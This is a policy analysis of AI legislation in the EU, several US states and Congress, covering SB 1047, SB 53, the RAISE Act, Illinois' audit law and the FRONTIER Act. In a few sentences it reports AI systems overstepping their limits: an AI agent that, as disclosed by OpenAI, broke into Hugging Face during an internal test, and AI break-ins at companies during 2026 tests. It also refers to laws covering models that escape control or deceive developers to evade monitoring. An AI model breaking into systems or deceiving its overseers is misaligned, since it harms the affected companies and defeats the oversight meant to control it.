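The European Union's AI Act shows that a law can weaken without a change of government. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, health care or law enforcement. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and these duties were scheduled to start two years later.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as part of a "digital omnibus," a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission had itself proposed the Act in 2021, also under Ursula von der Leyen, though the membership of the European Parliament had changed with the June 2024 election.

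The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, approved the delay in June 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months, and those built into products have until August 2, 2028, a delay of 24 months. These are the first formal amendments to the AI Act, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and they took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

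According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. That was a real problem, but it also gave opponents of the duties a respectable argument for postponing them. Other laws share this weakness. Illinois's audit duty, for example, depends on a supply of certified auditors that did not exist when the bill was debated. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also gained nothing over those that waited, so more may wait next time.

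The final text tightened some rules by banning more practices and giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the act keeps its basic approach of matching rules to risk. Key transparency duties began on August 2, 2026. The delay also did not affect the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had started a year earlier and matter more for frontier risks.

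### What the four cases add

The British and Canadian institutes, and CAISI in the United States, have outlasted bills meant to regulate the same technology. This comparison makes institutes look more durable than they are relative to legislation, because a bill needs a government to spend parliamentary time on it, while an existing institute needs only a minister who leaves it alone. The Korean and European laws also survived once legislators had passed them. Policies that are already running, whatever their form, seem more likely to survive than proposals.

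The survival of an institute also guarantees less than the survival of a law. The British institute has kept its staff and reputation for three years, but it still has no power to examine a model if the developer refuses access. It may have helped ministers put off a law, which would be an example of crowding out. However, the parliamentary committee used the institute's experience to argue for a stronger regulator, which could be the start of sequencing. So far there is more evidence that the institute has delayed a law than that it will lead to a stronger one.

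Support from several parties probably helps a law survive, but it doesn't guarantee that the law stays intact. The European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and the EU still delayed the law's main duties before they took effect. Both the old and the new governing parties accepted South Korea's law, but it was also easy to comply with, and one case isn't enough to tell whether it survived because of that or because of the parties' support.

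Delay has been more common than repeal. The EU moved its deadlines, South Korea suspended its penalties, and Britain has put off its bill for more than two years. None of the four jurisdictions has repealed an AI law. A government can delay a rule without arguing that it is wrong, and can delay it again later.

A delay can reduce the time a policy applies by as much as a substantial risk of repeal would. The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply for eight of the ten years after the act entered into force, and delaying them by 16 months removes 1.3 of those years. A 4% annual risk of repeal, the average rate at which the US government terminated the agencies in Lewis's study, would remove about as much on average. The delay is worse for anyone worried about the near future, because it removes 16 of the 29 months between the original deadline and the end of 2028.

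These four prominent cases come from rich democracies and were chosen because they had an AI policy to track. Only two had a binding AI law to repeal. The cases also aren't independent. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) describes how several countries shifted their focus from AI's dangers to its economic benefits as Trump took office, and how warnings from AI researchers and executives revived the safety debate in September 2026. Most importantly, in none of the four has a new government inherited a binding AI law that its own party had opposed.

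## Frontier AI bills in the US states

None of the main state AI laws has been through a change of governor, so their durability is also untested. But state legislatures have considered several versions of much the same bill since 2024, and their decisions are the best evidence of which rules for frontier developers win approval. California's governor vetoed a demanding version in 2024 and signed a less demanding one in 2025. New York and Illinois then enacted their own versions, while a similar bill failed in Utah.

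### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, lost some of its strictest provisions before it reached the governor. It originally required developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Amendments in August 2024 removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before a model had done harm, as Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

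The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override would have required two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had passed 59–7 and 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The legislature passed both bills, so the outcome depended on the governor.

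The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the signed law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm; don't use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it; publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model |
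| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train; some duties for large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue for damages | None added |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly | No requirement |
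| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that when Wiener announced amendments to SB 53, he ended one social media post with "No liability."

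SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. However, SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer simply for failing to publish its plan or breaking its own rules.

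SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025, an Assembly committee proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They made these changes "to address opposition concerns," according to the committee's updated analysis. At an event that November, Wiener indicated that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

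### What the cheaper bill gave up

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was the power to stop a dangerous release. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban before anyone was hurt. Under SB 53, a large developer that finds such a risk must publish a summary of its assessment, but it can still release the model unless its own safety plan forbids that.

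Because the state can fine a company for breaking its safety plan but not for writing a weak one, developers have a reason to promise less. Anthropic had pointed out this problem in its 2024 letter, warning that transparency rules alone would leave companies facing only the "very soft incentive of public disapproval." It recommended adding harder incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance. A year later, it endorsed SB 53, which has fines for broken promises but neither of those two incentives.

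The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could copy a frontier model without the developer having to tell California. Similarly, developers must report a model escaping their control only if someone is killed or injured. They must report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The AI break-ins at real companies during tests in 2026 would probably not have been reportable.

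SB 53's new whistleblower protections are also narrower than those in SB 1047. SB 1047 covered all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

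Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This could matter a lot if companies keep their most capable models for their own use. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments.

It is hard to say how much safety California lost overall. SB 1047 mainly required companies to take "reasonable care," and the courts might have needed years to settle what that meant. Even Anthropic thought only that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. The loss was large if fear of a lawsuit would have made companies test more carefully, but small if they would only have hired more lawyers.

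SB 53's own benefit is probably that it stops companies from weakening their existing practices. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, writing that it would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and that without the law competition might push them to cut back. Outsiders can now also accuse a company of breaking the law rather than just a promise. By February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

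### Who changed position

Anthropic moved from cautious support for SB 1047 to a full endorsement of SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the earlier bill's "precise tests" would have been too rigid and soon outdated. His objection fits SB 1047's earlier drafts better than its final text, which let developers design their own tests, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 letter.

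OpenAI and Meta also softened their positions, but only once the law was certain. Coulter reported that in 2024 OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and Meta warned that SB 1047 would make California unfavorable to AI development. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI told reporters it was "pleased" with the law as a path toward harmonization with the federal government, and Meta called it "a positive step," according to Fortune (2025). Neither had championed the bill beforehand. Trade groups with some of these companies as members, such as the Chamber of Progress, had urged Newsom to veto it. A company can therefore sound supportive in public while its trade association lobbies against the same bill.

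Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. If coverage had been the real reason for the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

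The lower cost to industry is a better explanation, but other things changed at the same time. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to recommend a policy, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match their report, so signing it meant accepting advice Newsom had requested. Newsom also faced less pressure from his own party to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had opposed SB 1047, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that it still had "substantial problems" after the August amendments. SB 53 may also have looked moderate partly because SB 1047 had come first.

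California is still the clearest case of a less burdensome AI safety bill, SB 53, succeeding after a more burdensome one, SB 1047, failed. SB 53 did not crowd out SB 1047, which had failed before SB 53 existed. But it could still crowd out a future liability bill if legislators come to think California has already dealt with frontier AI.

### New York

New York also weakened its frontier AI bill to get the governor's signature. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way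 in December 2025, and the agreed amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Transformer described the text of New York's bill as "severely weakened," apparently because technology investors and executives had requested changes. The revised text looked much like SB 53, although New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports instead of adopting California's 15 days.

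The cuts in New York are stronger evidence than California's about what it takes to win a governor's signature. Hochul and Bores were dealing with a single bill over six months, so there are fewer competing explanations, although California's signing of SB 53 in September had given Hochul a milder law to point to. But nobody knows whether Hochul would have vetoed the original bill, or whether she got more concessions than she needed. Bores defends the result by noting that he got a governor to sign an AI safety bill just after Trump had signed an executive order threatening states that regulate AI. The federal plan Bores published in February 2026, while running for Congress, would restore the RAISE Act's original requirement for independent safety testing.

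### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois copied California and New York but enacted a stricter law, which requires an annual audit. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 on May 22, 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three states' laws "very similar" apart from the audit. Fines in Illinois can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins, the same as in New York and three times California's limit.

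Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had removed from SB 53 ten months earlier to satisfy opponents. The Illinois audits start in 2028, two years before the California committee had planned to begin them. They are weaker than the audits SB 1047 would have required, because auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own plan, not whether it takes reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

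Copying California's safety plan requirement probably made the audit requirement easier to pass in Illinois. Large developers already had to publish a safety plan for California, so they could reuse most of that work. The audit was the main new requirement, and legislators could debate it almost by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, though neither had supported SB 1047 without reservations.

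The timing may also have helped. The Senate voted about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed even Trump's officials. Legislators who had just heard about Mythos might have accepted an audit requirement even without two earlier laws to copy. Only one state has added audits, so it isn't possible to tell how much each factor mattered.

The new requirement could also be repealed or delayed before it takes effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor don't begin until a year later. Opponents therefore have about eighteen months from the signing to seek a delay, as companies did successfully in the European Union.

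### Utah's failed bill

In Utah, a bill about as modest as SB 53 failed because of opposition from the White House rather than the governor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in the 2026 session. It used California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors.

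A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "an unfixable bill," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the cause, but the committee's vote suggests that the idea was not very controversial among Utah's legislators.

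By calling Utah's bill "unfixable", the White House ruled out the kind of bargain that worked in California and New York. Wiener and Bores won signatures by reducing what their bills would cost companies. Fiefia's bill would have cost companies little from the start, and the White House opposed Utah having one at all. A milder bill can win over a governor who worries about costs to companies, but it does little to persuade an opponent who thinks states shouldn't regulate frontier AI. Democratic governors signed all three enacted state frontier AI laws, so it remains unclear whether a Republican state can pass one while a Republican president objects.

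Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for the fight. In the June 23 Republican primary for a state Senate seat, he beat the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. He will join the Senate, where HB 286 died, in 2027. The result doesn't show that voters wanted the bill, because Fiefia was also known for a law that lets people move their social media data to rival services, and a local primary can depend on many things unrelated to AI. But other Republican legislators now have an example of someone who defied the White House on AI and then won easily.

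### Colorado's broader law

Colorado tried to regulate the uses of AI instead of the most capable models. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It placed duties on the companies that build these systems and the businesses that use them. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but expressed reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

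In August 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the start date of the state's AI Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. It then revised the act before the new date, so the version Governor Jared Polis originally signed never took effect. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers throughout, so the delay and revision did not result from a change in power.

New York and Illinois copied California's narrower approach of regulating frontier AI. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, many people had expected Colorado's approach to spread instead. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted at the start of that year that state lawmakers would focus on broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's.

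SB 53 probably met less opposition than Colorado's act partly because fewer companies have to comply with it. Colorado's act affected employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals, most of which didn't think of themselves as AI companies and many of which already had lobbyists. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers, at least one of which wanted the law. This supports keeping catastrophic risk in a separate bill. Combining SB 53 with rules on hiring software might have won support from some civil rights groups, but it would also have given thousands of businesses a reason to oppose the bill.

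### Stronger rules, or the weakest acceptable ones?

A hopeful reading of this record is that states build stronger rules by copying each other. California required large developers to publish their safety plans, New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations, and Illinois added outside audits. Newsom encouraged this in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), offering California's law as "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders."

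The other reading is that the industry has found the weakest law it can accept and is helping to spread it. All three laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. None includes SB 1047's duty of care, release ban or requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York had approved a release ban but later dropped it. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now endorses the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. KQED gave this interpretation in the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

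Each reading seems right about a different kind of rule. States have added ways to check what developers say about their safety work, such as faster reports and audits, but nothing that would let a government or court stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. An audit that judged whether a safety plan was good enough would be a natural next step from the Illinois law. A release ban would be a much bigger step, because the governors of California and New York both declined to accept one and no state has enacted one since.

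Later states can make existing rules more durable by copying them, even if they add nothing new. Frontier developers sell their models nationwide, and legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). If California repealed SB 53, developers would still have similar duties in New York and Illinois.

To estimate roughly how much this could help, suppose each of the three laws has a 4% chance of ending each year, the average for the federal agencies in Lewis's study. Each law would then have about a 34% chance of ending within ten years. If the three risks were independent, the chance that all three would end is 34% cubed, or about 4%. Only Illinois requires audits, so the audit requirement has no such backup.

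The risks are partly shared across the three states. The same companies lobby in all three state capitals, and a recession or a change in public opinion could affect every state at once. The most serious shared risk is a federal law that overrides all three states' rules, in which case it would not matter how many other states had copied them.

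## AI bills in Congress

Congress has twice refused to override state AI laws and has never passed binding safety rules for frontier developers. Members now negotiate over the two issues together, because many of the companies that would have to follow federal rules want Congress to stop states from adding more. Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over both while Trump remains president. Any bill that hasn't become law by then expires and must be reintroduced.

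### What passes and what stalls

The best-known AI law that Congress has passed since Trump returned to office is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and victims could describe how such images had harmed them. Frontier safety bills have had no comparable champion in the White House, and the disasters they are meant to prevent haven't happened.

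Even bills on popular subjects can stall in Congress. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them. It passed the Senate on January 13, 2026, but the law firm Steptoe's August bill tracker listed no House vote (Steptoe, 2026).

Bills that support research and testing do well in committee. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent a program that gives academic researchers computing power. Most of the other bills it approved that day would set up voluntary guidelines or training programs.

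*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills that had cleared the committee had reached the House floor. The day before, 107 Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

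Committee votes are weak evidence, partly because the speaker decides what reaches the floor and sponsors avoid fights to win the votes. The CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year for the office. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. A Democrat, Luz Rivas, told the committee that Republicans had threatened to pull a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about the centers' effects on nearby communities. The unanimous vote on the CAISI bill therefore shows that both parties want the office to exist, but not that they would fund it to test many models.

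Cosponsors are even weaker evidence, because members give up almost nothing by signing on to a bill. Even a bill that would cost companies little needs someone powerful to put time into it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has sponsors from both parties and would cost most companies very little. It went to a House committee in May 2025, but eighteen months later the committee still hadn't held a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

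### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, attached a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. States that enforced AI laws would have lost federal funding. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the freeze.

That margin greatly exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for the amendment once his side had lost. By September he was calling the idea "not at all dead," according to Butler (2025) in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption. Supporters tried again that autumn by attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

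Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal program that pays for broadband. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions.

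The federal push against state AI laws has probably worked mostly as a threat so far. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state had been planning to revise the act anyway, so it is hard to say how much the suits mattered. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

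On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Supporters of preemption had offered little in return for it until June 4, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, as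 would the limits on state regulation.

Two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions and consumer groups opposed it, as did some groups that wanted its safety rules. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it didn't justify overriding the states (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, including Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had opposed.

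On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would override state rules for AI developers only on outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. This won over at least one critic of the June draft, the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to a Trahan statement published by Capitol Releases.

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations," which could mean that laws already in force survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that the clause is aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois. The summary also gives no end date for the override of state law, which had narrowed since June but had possibly become permanent.

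On November 19, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that replaced the ceiling with a floor. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. They cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

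### Preemption as the price of safety rules

A company that dislikes federal safety rules may still support them if they replace something it dislikes more. An invented example shows how the trade works. Suppose existing state laws cost a developer $10 million a year, and it expects future state laws to add $15 million. A federal bill would cost it $20 million and cover everything that the existing state laws require. Without the bill, the developer expects to pay

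10 + 15 = $25 million a year.

If the bill is a ceiling, the developer pays $20 million, so it saves $5 million by supporting the bill. If the bill is a floor, states can still pass their future laws, and the developer pays

20 + 15 = $35 million a year.

The developer now has a reason to fight the bill. It would accept federal duties that cost up to $25 million in exchange for a ceiling, but only up to $10 million with a floor.

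The example also implies that active states make industry willing to accept more from Congress. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Because the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, it is better evidence of how much the industry wants preemption than of what preemption is worth.

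Industry will concede less in Congress if it can get uniform rules without a federal law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this "reverse federalism," meaning that states create a national standard by passing matching laws. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company that can accept the three existing state laws mainly needs protection from a fourth state passing a different one.

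At a debate on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted consistent rules. Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest protections any state has passed. This could satisfy both of them at first, since no state would then have a stricter law, but they would still disagree about future laws. Fiefia, who also spoke, thought even a temporary freeze was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

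Trading federal safety duties for a freeze on state laws also carries a risk that depends on how Congress writes the law. Under the June draft, the duties and the freeze would have expired together, so neither side could have kept its half of the bargain alone. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such link. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for coverage, so a hostile official could exempt most developers while the limits on state laws stayed in place. However, the bill tells the official to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, a requirement a court could enforce. State attorneys general could also seek fines, so federal officials couldn't block enforcement simply by doing nothing. Setting a minimum level of coverage in the statute would remove most of the remaining risk.

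### What the main bills would do

The table lists the main proposals roughly from least to most costly for AI developers, except for the chip bills, which come last because their costs fall mostly on other companies.

| Proposal | Main burden | Visible support | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to write CAISI into law | None on developers | Unanimous committee vote | Cleared committee in June |
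| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | Small until an employee reports a danger | Sponsors from both parties | In committee since May 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluations; a court can block a model | Anthropic | Not introduced; Anthropic promised to revise part of it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers must be able to shut systems down when ordered to | A sponsor from each party | In committee since July |
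| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, outside judgment of safety measures, emergency orders | 11 cosponsors from both parties | In committee since July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on advanced AI development | Progressive members | Introduced in September |
| Three chip export bills | Lost sales for makers of chips and chipmaking tools | Leaders of both parties | Cleared for the final defense bill, which has not passed |

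The FRONTIER Act would go further than any state law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, but its duties rise in steps:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it.
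- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

No state has enacted a requirement like the last one. The fines are also larger. A developer that published its safety plan 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing and go to court.

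These limits might appeal to developers after the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might still use export controls by citing a different reason. The administration may also prefer its current freedom to a power limited by deadlines and judges.

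Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the simpler AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill might not have covered that incident. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so the bill might not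 cover a new model in its first months, depending on how regulators define a system.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would presumably stay on until the government won, whereas the FRONTIER Act would normally keep it off while the developer contested the order. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

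On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that under his proposal the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An outline is easier to publish than a bill, so the next text Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence of what the company would accept.

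Some members want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a less drastic but still burdensome bill. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley's support suggests that a few Republican senators may accept strict rules.

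### Chip exports and the defense bill

The annual defense bill has become law every year for decades, so members of Congress try to attach other measures to it, as they did with Trump's AI research program. This year three chip export bills have the best chance.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach all three to a larger bill, and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to pass the final version.

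Earlier votes were a poor guide to this outcome. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42–2 in January, but the defense bill that the House later passed contained nothing comparable, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Negotiators added the export restrictions in private after the House vote.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House both times. The most obvious change is the scandal over Jensen Huang's links to a suspected Chinese agent, which weakened Nvidia, the company that had led the lobbying.

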